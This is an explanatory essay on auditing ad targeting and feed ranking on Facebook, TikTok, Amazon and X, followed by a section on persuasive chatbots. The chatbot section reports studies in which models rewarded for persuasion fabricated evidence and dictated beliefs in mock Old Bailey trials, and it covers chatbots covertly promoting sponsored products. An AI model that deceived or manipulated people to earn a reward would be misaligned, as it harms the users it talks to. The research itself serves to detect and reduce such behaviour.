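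In one study, a component counts as responsible if switching it off would reverse the result, either by itself or after other changes that leave the result as it was. The study applied this test to 258,809 cases from three public datasets, using three methods of combining the lists. Depending on the dataset and method, 4 to 16 percent of cases had at least one responsible component. Switching off one component at a time found at most 7.45 percent of the responsible components, and only 0.36 percent in one setup.

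This definition of responsibility is generous. Many people would hesitate to blame a method that matters only after three others are removed, and in most cases no component met even this standard. But the experiment shows that a test of one component can miss its effect because other components compensate for it. The researchers also had to rerun every later stage after each change. Nine methods that can each be on or off give 512 combinations. A live platform has many more parts, and Li and colleagues don't claim that anyone could try every combination there.

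### The reasons Facebook gives

Facebook puts a button labeled "Why am I seeing this?" beside each advertisement. To test whether the explanations it gives are true, Andreou and colleagues wrote a browser extension that collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 users, then ran 135 advertising campaigns aimed at those users. In 96 of the campaigns, at least one user saw the advertisement, so the researchers could compare Facebook's explanation with the audience they had chosen.

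In 79 experiments, researchers targeted Facebook ads at people who had two or three particular attributes, such as an interest in both video games and photography. Facebook's explanation never gave more than one of these attributes as a reason. When the attributes were of the same type, it gave the one most common among Facebook users. When they were of different types, age group or other demographic attributes took priority over interests, and interests over behavior.

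An advertiser could use these rules to hide its targeting criteria. For example, if it combined a sensitive interest with a very common one, Facebook's explanation would probably mention only the common one. According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews advertisements before they run. That might stop some of them, but it would not make the explanation more complete.

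Some explanations also included things the advertiser had never chosen. In 65 experiments, the researchers set no location, yet every explanation included a statement that the advertiser might want to reach people in the place where the user was. If an advertiser used information from a data broker, such as a person's income, the explanation included the broker's name but not the information.

Andreou and colleagues left the auction for future work, so even a complete list of the advertiser's choices would have covered only part of the process. Those choices have probably become less important, because Meta now offers advertisers tools that find an audience based on what people have bought, browsed and clicked. For *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users. Among those for local businesses and services, 67 percent came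 with only generic reasons, such as being an adult in the United States. They suspect that Meta's tools had picked the audience, though they couldn't see which advertisers used them. If so, the explanation may have accurately described the advertiser's instructions while revealing almost nothing about why that person saw the advertisement.

They also tested whether people could act on what they learned. Facebook lets users ask to "see less" of a topic, and the researchers randomly assigned some participants to do this for parenting or weight control:

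| Topic | Group | Related ads before | Related ads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | Asked to see less | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting | Did not ask | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control | Asked to see less | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control | Did not ask | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. Only 46 people used the control for parenting and 28 for weight control, so it may have had a modest effect that the study was too small to detect. The researchers had also asked participants who saw no related advertisements to visit related companies' websites, which probably explains some of the increases. Still, the control clearly did not eliminate the advertisements.

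### The reasons TikTok gives

A false explanation is easier to catch when the researcher controls everything the account has done. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, set up automated TikTok accounts and collected the app's reasons for recommending each video. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of its recommended videos.

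TikTok's explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". These may sometimes be the real reasons a video was shown, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes a study that found only about 30 to 50 percent of videos were personalized to users' interests and past actions. But because generic reasons appeared every time, a user couldn't tell which videos TikTok chose for her in particular.

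Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, found that marking a TikTok video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove a topic from a feed, but that TikTok had buried this option in its interface. When their test accounts stopped marking videos, the unwanted topic came to dominate many of the feeds again. Someone trying to avoid videos about dieting might therefore have to keep marking them.

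### Jobs for lumberjacks and cashiers

People can request an explanation only for an advertisement they have seen. If a platform shows a job advertisement to men and not to women, the women can't ask why. Ali and colleagues looked for this kind of unevenness by spending more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements. They set the same target audience and budget for different advertisements, then compared who saw each one.

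Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was as much as 90 percent male and 72 percent white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75 percent Black. Audiences for housing ads also varied, from about 51 percent Black for some ads to more than 72 percent for others. The researchers point out that these figures describe their own ads, not job or housing ads in general.

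Further experiments identified some of the causes. Identical advertisements reached audiences that were over 55 percent men when their budgets were very low, and under 45 percent men when their budgets were high. The likely reason is that women cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them. Content had an even larger effect. An advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience that was over 80 percent men, and one about cosmetics an audience that was over 90 percent women.

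Ali and colleagues tested whether Facebook was only reacting to its users' behavior, for example by learning to stop showing women the bodybuilding advertisement because they ignored it. They made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw blank white squares but software could still read the pictures. Facebook still delivered them to different audiences. People could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the pictures and predicted who would like them.

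Meta has since changed its system. In 2022, it settled a case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to reduce uneven delivery of housing advertisements, and it later extended the change to jobs and credit. For each advertisement, it calculates

$$\text{variance}=\frac12\sum_g|E_g-D_g|$$

*D*<sub>g</sub> is group *g*'s share of the times the advertisement appeared. *E*<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of all the advertising that the eligible audience saw in the previous 30 days. If men and women each saw half of that advertising but the new advertisement appears to men 40 percent of the time, the variance is 0.1. Meta then raises or lowers bids to shrink the gap. Among housing advertisements that appear at least 1,000 times, 91.7 percent must have a gender variance of 0.1 or less.

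Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements, one with this adjustment and one without. The adjustment reduced the variance, but the advertisements reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. The target is also based on how many times an advertisement appears, not how many people see it, so Meta could meet it by showing the same women the same advertisement repeatedly. An outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the totals, so the reviewer can confirm the arithmetic but has little means of verifying the data behind it.

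Imana and colleagues split the budget into a separate campaign for each group, which cost less and reached more people in every group. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) adapted this idea for a US state agency that was using Google to advertise help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but in 2024 its advertisements had consistently gone more often to users whom Google labeled male. Google can't assign a gender to some users, and a campaign aimed only at men and women would exclude them. Corpus and Koenecke therefore kept part of the budget for a campaign that could reach these users. This reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting everyone by gender.

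These researchers found out who saw an advertisement and some of the reasons why, which the notices on the advertisements had not revealed. Experiments with test accounts can also show that a feed is skewed. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) is based on one such experiment in three US states. But a skewed feed doesn't show that the company intended the skew, since a system designed only to hold people's attention could produce the same result.

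### Explaining a copy of Amazon's ranking

Outsiders who can't query a system sometimes collect its outputs, train their own model to imitate it, and explain the copy. The newsroom The Markup used such a copy to investigate how Amazon ranks products. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with The Markup's copy and four others, which predicted Amazon's rankings with similar accuracy (69 to 72 percent).

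According to SHAP, The Markup's copy of Amazon's system relied most on whether the product was one of Amazon's own brands, followed by its reviews. But SHAP gave different results for another copy that was just as accurate. Amazon could dispute such an audit by pointing to the second copy, and an outsider would have no good way to show which copy worked more like the real system. All the copies were also wrong about 30 percent of the time, so even a perfect explanation of one of them might not apply to Amazon's system.

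Rawal and colleagues propose a method that needs neither a copy nor new queries. It learns to guess the system's output *C*(*x*) from whatever subset *J* of the inputs someone happens to know:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(G+\sum_{j\in J}f_j(x_j)\Bigr)$$

*G* is the starting guess, each *f*<sub>j</sub> is the amount by which knowing input *j* should change that guess, and *F* converts the total into a prediction. The method also found that Amazon's own brands mattered most. It gave a high rank to whether Amazon was the seller, which the explanations of the copies had not shown.

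The method shows which facts help predict Amazon's ranking, but not which ones Amazon uses. If products sold by Amazon tend to arrive faster, and the system rewards fast delivery, the method could attribute a product's high rank to its seller even if the system ignores who the seller is. Rawal and colleagues argue that this kind of evidence is enough for some purposes, since EU competition rules for large platforms don't strictly require proof of cause. Proving cause would require changing only a product's seller and seeing whether its rank changed, which Amazon could do much more easily than an outsider.

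Their method does have an advantage when an operator wants to deceive. SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial cases, which a dishonest operator can program it to recognize. Rawal and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with models that relied on race or gender in real cases but not in artificial ones. In all but one of ten experiments, SHAP and LIME identified race or gender as the most important input no more than 5 percent of the time. The new method, which uses only real cases, did so more than 89 percent of the time.

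### What X's code shows

X has gone further than most platforms by publishing code. In March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, it released much of the software behind its "For You" feed. The ranking model predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, and the system added them up:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here *p*<sub>k</sub> is the predicted chance of a reaction and *w*<sub>k</sub> is the value the company put on it. The accompanying notes listed values of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Suppose one post has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, while another has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply. Leaving other reactions aside, the first scores 0.185 and the second 0.425. The system would rank the second post higher, although it is less likely to get a like.

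These values directly show part of what the system optimizes for, which no notice to users does. They show that the company was willing to give up many likes for a few more replies, but not whether it cared if the replies were angry. The release left out the training data, the models' trained weights and the advertising code, so outsiders could read the formula but couldn't calculate what any given person would see.

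In January 2026, X published the code for a new version of its feed-ranking system, built around a neural network adapted from its Grok language model. The code listed the reactions that the network predicts but not how much weight X gives each one, so the release revealed more about how the system was built than about what X designed it to achieve.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms the main parameters that determine what they recommend and how users can change them. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms owe this disclosure to all users, separately from an individual's right to an explanation of a decision about her. A platform could meet the disclosure requirement by listing watch time, likes and location, without disclosing how much each counts or what the company tunes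 the feed to increase.

The Act also bans ads based on profiling when the platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or sexual orientation. The largest platforms must pay for an outside audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024.

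The auditors of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that users could find and change the settings for their recommendations. YouTube's auditors said they had compared recommendations before and after a change and found that the settings influenced them, but did not report by how much. TikTok's auditors said they couldn't get enough evidence to determine whether the settings had worked throughout the period. They were the most open about the limits of their work, and they gave a negative conclusion, while the other auditors gave positive ones.

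The checks on advertising were narrower still. YouTube's auditors confirmed that advertisers could not select sensitive categories, and TikTok's auditors confirmed that its software blocked forbidden keywords. Neither check shows whether a model reaches the same people by other means. For example, a system that never uses health data might still learn that people who watch certain exercise videos late at night respond to advertisements for diet pills, and some of those people will have eating disorders. Solarova and colleagues, who saw only the public versions of the reports, recommend using simulated users to test what the systems do. The confidential parts may describe more thorough tests.

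Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to go beyond the auditors' conclusions and request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The European Commission has also begun to enforce the Act. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and for the poor state of its public ad archive. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay and the personalized feed. The TikTok case is closer to the question of whether a system takes advantage of its users.

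### What each kind of access can show

The evidence so far suggests how much an investigator could learn from each kind of access:

| Access | Inputs used | Uneven delivery | Exploitation of vulnerable people | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the user | A few, sometimes wrong | No | No | No |
| Test accounts and test ads | The ones the tester varies | Yes | Whether signs of distress bring more harmful material | Indirect clues |
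| Data donated by users | Correlations | Yes, among the donors | What vulnerable donors saw and, with surveys, how they fared | Indirect clues |
| Code | Those the code names | No | Only if the code singles people out | Yes, if it includes the value of each reaction |
| Trained weights | Yes, for that model | Only with realistic data to run through it | Whether the model detects signs of distress | What the model predicts, but not why the operator wants it |
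| Logs and experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone measures harm | What the system increases in practice |
| Internal documents | Those that staff recorded | If the operator measured it | What the operator knew | Yes, if staff wrote it down honestly |

Test accounts are cheap, and software can now run them. Le (2025) describes a program that learns which actions push TikTok's feed toward a chosen topic. But a test account has no real user who could be harmed, and findings may become outdated. Solarova and colleagues note that an explanation feature they had studied on TikTok was gone by the time they wrote their paper. Donated data come from real people, but volunteers may differ from other users, as *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) acknowledges about its own sample.

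Researchers with access to a model's trained weights could use a probe to check whether the model detects signs of distress, then change the relevant activation to see whether this affects its predictions. However, other parts of the system could cancel out or reproduce the effect.

Internal documents can reveal things that testing would not. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released company documents. According to Solarova and colleagues, they showed that Facebook's system amplified divisive content and prioritized engagement over users' well-being. Internal documents can be selective or out of date, so they are most convincing when logs or experiments agree with them.

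### Testing whether a system exploits vulnerability

Castleman and Korolova cite research in which people with a history of disordered eating said that targeted advertisements had made them more anxious about food and exercise. Solarova and colleagues cite a report that TikTok recommended videos about eating disorders to vulnerable users within minutes of their joining. These findings suggest harm, but they don't show how much of it came from the targeting. Uneven delivery alone isn't enough evidence of harm either, since the debt charity in the earlier example would also target people in debt.

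A system exploits vulnerability if it reaches people because of a condition that makes them more likely to accept something that harms them. The best way to test whether the loan system does this would be an experiment on the real platform. Investigators would first need to identify people in financial distress without relying on the platform's guesses, perhaps by asking debt advisers' clients to volunteer. They would also recruit people of similar age and income who were not in distress.

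The platform would then randomly assign half of each group to an altered system. This system might ignore late-night browsing, searches for debt help and anything that closely predicts them, or it might count loans repaid instead of clicks. Every stage, including the auction, would have to run again under the new rules. The lender would also need a separate budget for each half. Otherwise, money it no longer spent on one half would buy more advertisements for the other and exaggerate the difference.

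Six months later, the investigators would compare how many people in each group had taken the loan and missed payments:

$$\Delta=\bigl(H_V^{\text{current}}-H_V^{\text{altered}}\bigr)-\bigl(H_O^{\text{current}}-H_O^{\text{altered}}\bigr)$$

*H* is the share of people harmed, *V* stands for the people in distress and *O* for the others. If the altered system reduced the share from 6 to 3 percent among people in distress and from 1.2 to 1.0 percent among the others, Δ would be 2.8 percentage points. That would be strong evidence that the current system does extra harm to people in distress through the things the altered version changed. Reliably detecting a fall from 6 to 3 percent would require about 750 people in distress in each half of the experiment, and measuring Δ precisely would require more. Large platforms have plenty of users, and nobody in the experiment would be treated worse than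 they are now.

The experiment could show that the system exploits people without showing that anyone intended it to. To show intent, investigators would need the records of the company's own tests. If staff had compared two versions, seen that one led to more missed payments among people in distress, and kept it because it earned more, the company could hardly call the result an accident. A company that had never measured missed payments would have no such records, so finding none would not clear it.

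## What explanations reveal about persuasive chatbots

Unlike an advertising system, which chooses among messages that people have written, a chatbot writes its own and can change its approach after every reply. If a lender's chatbot talks a woman in debt into an expensive loan, she can reread the whole conversation and still not know what the chatbot was doing or why.

### Five parts of a persuasion strategy

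The word "strategy" covers at least five things here, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Part | In the loan conversation | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | The chatbot stresses that the offer ends tonight | Reading the text, or having software label it |
| Tailoring | It talks about low monthly payments because it takes her for a low earner | Comparing its answers to different people, or probing its activations |
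| Objective | The lender trained it to increase applications | Training rewards, instructions and company records |
| Recognizing falsehood | It gives a false interest rate, and may or may not register that the rate is false | Questioning the model, or examining its activations |
| Effect | She becomes more willing to borrow | A randomized experiment |

Knowing one part of the explanation for a chatbot's behavior doesn't establish the others. If a lender's chatbot says an offer ends tonight, that line could come from the lender's instructions, from training that rewarded the chatbot for getting people to apply, or from sales text it learned to imitate.

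### Rewarding a prosecutor for convictions

To see what a purely persuasive objective does to a model, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, set up mock trials. They took 1,221 cases heard at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913, and kept 100 of them for testing. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence for each case, so the researchers could check whether its claims had any basis. It made three arguments, and after each one the juror gave a probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was

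$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f$$

where μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is the probability after the third argument, and *r*<sub>f</sub> is a small bonus for using the right format. Nothing in the formula rewards honesty.

A "stubborn" juror started at 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. Over 100 training steps, the average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the model Qwen3-4B and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger Qwen3-8B.

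The researchers then had a language model label each transcript for 42 strategies. They considered 31 acceptable, such as storytelling or appeals to logic, and called the other 11 misaligned because they distort the facts or coerce the listener. The average number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25 percent. With the stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that did not exist and surveillance video from a pub, although the case predates video recording. It also said the evidence now put the probability of guilt above 90 percent, which the researchers count as dictating a belief instead of arguing for it.

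The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present," so an investigator who saw the instructions but not the reward would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model had learned to do.

The researchers also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so it had little reason to doubt an invented note. Fabrication probably worked better on this juror than it would on a person who could be suspicious. But the fabrication carried over to two settings the researchers had not used in training, where the model had to interest a buyer in a house or give a patient nutrition advice. Qwen3-8B's fabricated claims more than doubled in those settings.

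### Which techniques went with larger shifts

Comparing the attempts in which the prosecutor fabricated with those in which it didn't can give the wrong answer. Imagine two cases with the same number of attempts. In one, the evidence is strong, the juror ends at 0.90 on average, and the prosecutor fabricates in 20 percent of attempts. In the other, the evidence is weak, the average is 0.50, and the prosecutor fabricates in 80 percent. Suppose that within each case, attempts with fabrication end 0.05 higher than honest ones. When the cases are pooled, attempts with fabrication still average only about 0.60, while honest ones average about 0.80. Fabrication looks harmful to the prosecutor only because it is more common where the evidence is weak.

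Wei and colleagues dealt with this by computing an adjusted correlation over 8,800 transcripts:

$$r_k=\operatorname{Corr}\bigl(x_{ik}-\alpha^{(k)}_{c(i)}-\beta^{(k)}_{g(i)},\;\; y_i-\alpha^{(y)}_{c(i)}-\beta^{(y)}_{g(i)}\bigr)$$

Here *x*<sub>ik</sub> is 1 if transcript *i* uses strategy *k* and 0 if not, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is the juror's final probability. Each α removes what is typical of that model and prompt type, and each β does the same for that case. A positive result means that when the prosecutor used a strategy more than expected for that case and setup, the juror also ended up more convinced than expected.

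Misrepresenting real evidence, dictating beliefs and giving false information had some of the strongest positive correlations. Anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point) and appeals to logic did too. Honest techniques apparently worked as well, but the reward did not favor them.

The correlation still doesn't prove that any strategy moved the juror. The prosecutor chose its strategies as the trial went on and could read the juror's earlier replies. It might have been more likely to announce that guilt now exceeded 90 percent when the juror was already wavering, in which case the juror's belief led to the strategy. Strategies also tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A better test would delete only the invented note from a finished argument and show both versions to fresh copies of the same juror.

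The model that assigned the labels is also a black box. For a readable alternative, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, score English text on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, using 55 more specific cues. Most of the cues rely on word lists and simple rules. If a text has *r* matches per 100 tokens, the score for many cues is

$$1-e^{-0.5r}$$

so two matches give 0.63, and further matches add less and less. Anyone can trace a score to the words that produced it. When people compared high-scoring and low-scoring texts without seeing the scores, they agreed with the index 86.2 percent of the time.

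The index does not check whether anything is true, so an invented statistic raises the evidence score as much as a real one. It also does not predict persuasion reliably. In 77.5 percent of cases, it correctly guessed which of two arguments people would find more convincing. But on a dataset that recorded whether people's attitudes changed, it was right only 53.3 percent of the time, while always answering "no change" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. An investigator could use the index to show that one chatbot uses urgency more than another, but would need a list of the facts, as in the Old Bailey trials, to find fabrications.

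### Lie or mistake?

A false statement in a transcript may be a lie, or the model may have failed to notice that it was false. Wei and colleagues tried to tell these apart by collecting fabricated claims from three points in training and asking the models whether each claim was true of the case.

The researchers asked the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case, the evidence and the claim outside the trial. In the other, they replayed the trial until just before the model had made the claim, and then the judge interrupted with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. In one case, about a man killed in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

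The models accepted more fabrications as true when in role than when researchers asked them directly. As training went on, they also got worse at recognizing the same fabrications, even though the claims they invented late in training were easier to spot than the early ones.

A chatbot that makes a false claim appears to be deceiving if it labels the claim false when asked directly, and mistaken if it labels the claim true. The transcript alone can't distinguish the two, because the claim reads the same in both cases. Direct questioning doesn't fully settle it either. A model that answers correctly may have worked out the answer only because someone asked. If the model is playing a prosecutor, the role gives it a reason to endorse a useful claim, so a wrong answer could itself be a lie, although the researchers interpret it as a sign of more hallucination under pressure.

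Additional training in spotting false claims did not stop the models from making them. The models became nearly perfect at spotting such claims, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies per trial as before.

Instructions didn't work well either. Giving the models definitions of the forbidden strategies reduced their use by 6.2 percent for Qwen3-4B and 13.8 percent for Qwen3-8B. Training on examples of arguments without those strategies reduced it further, but most of the benefit disappeared once training rewarded belief shift again. In some transcripts, the model identified the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and then used them in its argument.

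Changing the objective worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the labeling model found. Combined with the written definitions, this cut misaligned strategies by 56.7 percent for the smaller model and 55.3 percent for the larger. Adding clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini brought the reductions to 72.1 and 60.5 percent. But the models became less persuasive. With the clean examples, their belief shift grew by 31.0 and 48.5 percent, compared with roughly 76 and 132 percent in the original runs. Coercion fell more than distortion.

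These reductions may be somewhat overstated. The same model acted as the juror, imposed the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies afterward, so the prosecutors could have learned techniques that it fails to detect. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts on 30 transcripts, some of which came from penalized models. That is reassuring, but the sample was small, and the reviewers saw the model's verdicts before giving their own.

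### Probes for persuasion and for the listener

An investigator with access to a model's activations could use probes to follow a conversation turn by turn. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to detect whether the listener was being won over, whether the speaker was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility, and what sort of personality the listener had. They needed only about 100 examples of each category, which GPT-4o wrote.

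In a conversation about giving to charity, the first probe's estimate dropped sharply when the listener refused. It rose again when the two said goodbye, apparently because the probe wrongly scored "Have a nice day!" as agreement. The strategy probe was harder to assess because a person and GPT-4 agreed only modestly on the correct labels (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). No method did best on every personality trait.

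A more basic limit is that Jaipersaud and colleagues took the activations from Llama-3.2-3b, a small model that was only reading the conversations. The persuaders were people or other models, so the probes show what a model can detect by reading the text, but don't directly show what the persuader was computing. To learn what the lender's chatbot was computing, an investigator would need activations from the chatbot itself.

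Researchers have studied tailoring more directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on invented conversations. The researchers also changed the model's activations to see whether its answers would change. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model's answer at first included both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted the activations toward low socioeconomic status, the answer was that there were no direct flights.

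They then built a dashboard that displayed the probes' estimates during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. One man kept getting recommendations for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The estimate of his gender was wrong, but it seems to have matched the chatbot's classification, which is what matters for explaining the dresses.

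The probes' high accuracy doesn't establish that the model has a picture of its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple program with no language model could predict the same four characteristics 91 to 98 percent of the time from the users' wording alone, so the probes might have been picking up traces of that wording in the activations. The model may still have a picture of its user, and the Hawaii experiment is better evidence that it does. But that experiment has the same weakness as the rhyming experiment with the mouse, because an added pattern can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use it. A stronger test would remove the pattern during ordinary conversations and check whether the tailoring stops.

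Later work has extended these tools. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reads and steers 13 characteristics in three open models. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind a model's guesses about its user, though in a contrived task where the model filled in the user's imaginary Wikipedia entry. Neither study shows a model using its guesses to persuade someone.

Outsiders can also test for tailoring without access to the model's activations. *DAIQ* (2025) compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answers when told that the user is a man or a woman. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's neutral answer was closer to its answer for a man, while its answer for a woman added life goals and discipline.

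### What changes real people's minds

None of these methods measures a chatbot's effect on a person. Measuring that requires a randomized experiment, in which some people have a persuasive conversation and others a neutral one.

The largest such study is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. It involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers could then compare the things that might make a chatbot more persuasive:

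| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer GPT-4o instead of an older one, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Picking the reply that a trained model expected to persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Giving it personal information about the user | 0.43 |

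Personal information made surprisingly little difference. So even if a probe shows that a chatbot has detailed information about its user, that information may add little to the chatbot's influence, at least on political opinions.

The number of checkable claims mattered more. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Yet the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information, though this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

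*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against people, including debating champions who had prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to human writing speed and message length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Because the researchers imposed this limit, the result is more than a correlation, but shorter and slower messages also differ in ways other than the number of claims.

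People in these conversations could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. This fits what happened in the Old Bailey trials. If making more claims persuades people and they can't tell which are true, training for persuasion rewards a model for making many claims but not for checking them.

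Five to ten months later, the models' average effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not.

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of the eight approaches, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A lender wants customers to apply for loans, so an investigator who measured only what customers believed about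 loans could miss the technique that most increased applications.

The closest study to the loan example concerns shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book, after secretly marking a random fifth of the books as sponsored:

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
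| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. When the chatbot promoted books without labels, only 22.3 percent of people noticed any bias, and 14.6 percent noticed when it had instructions to hide what it was doing. A customer's impression that a chatbot treated her fairly is therefore poor evidence that it did.

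### Investigating the lender's chatbot from outside

An investigator who can only talk to the lender's chatbot could still label its persuasive techniques and check its claims about interest rates and fees against the loan contract. She could also test whether it tailors its answers to customers in distress. She would write two scripts that differ only in whether the customer is distressed, and run each many times because a chatbot's answers vary. If it recommended the expensive loan in 40 percent of conversations with the distressed customer and 25 percent with the other, she would need about 150 conversations per script to detect the difference reliably.

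The investigator could also look for signs of a hidden preference. The promoting chatbots in the bookshop added caveats and warnings to other books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, while a chatbot with no instruction to persuade described both kinds in much the same way. Salvi and colleagues had chosen the sponsored books at random, so only the promotion could explain the gap. A lender's favorite loan, however, might get warmer descriptions because it suits more people, so the investigator would have to compare the chatbot's recommendations with those of an independent adviser who saw the same customer details.

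Suppose she found that the chatbot consistently steered people in distress toward an unsuitable loan. As with the loan advertisement, she would need the lender's records to show that the lender had intended this. Those records should include the training rewards, because the instructions alone could mislead her, as they would have misled the Old Bailey prosecutor. If the chatbot also misstated the interest rate, she could ask it whether the rate was correct. But to investigate whether it had internally represented the rate as wrong while talking to a customer, she would need the weights, so that she could replay the conversation and examine the activations.

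She could measure the effect on belief herself by recruiting volunteers and randomly assigning half to talk to the chatbot about loans and half to talk about something neutral. But paid volunteers who agree to a nine-minute chat may not react like customers who are short of money, and they won't take out real loans. To measure the effect on borrowing, she would need the lender's logs and its help with an experiment like the one proposed for the loan advertisement, but comparing chatbots trained for different objectives.
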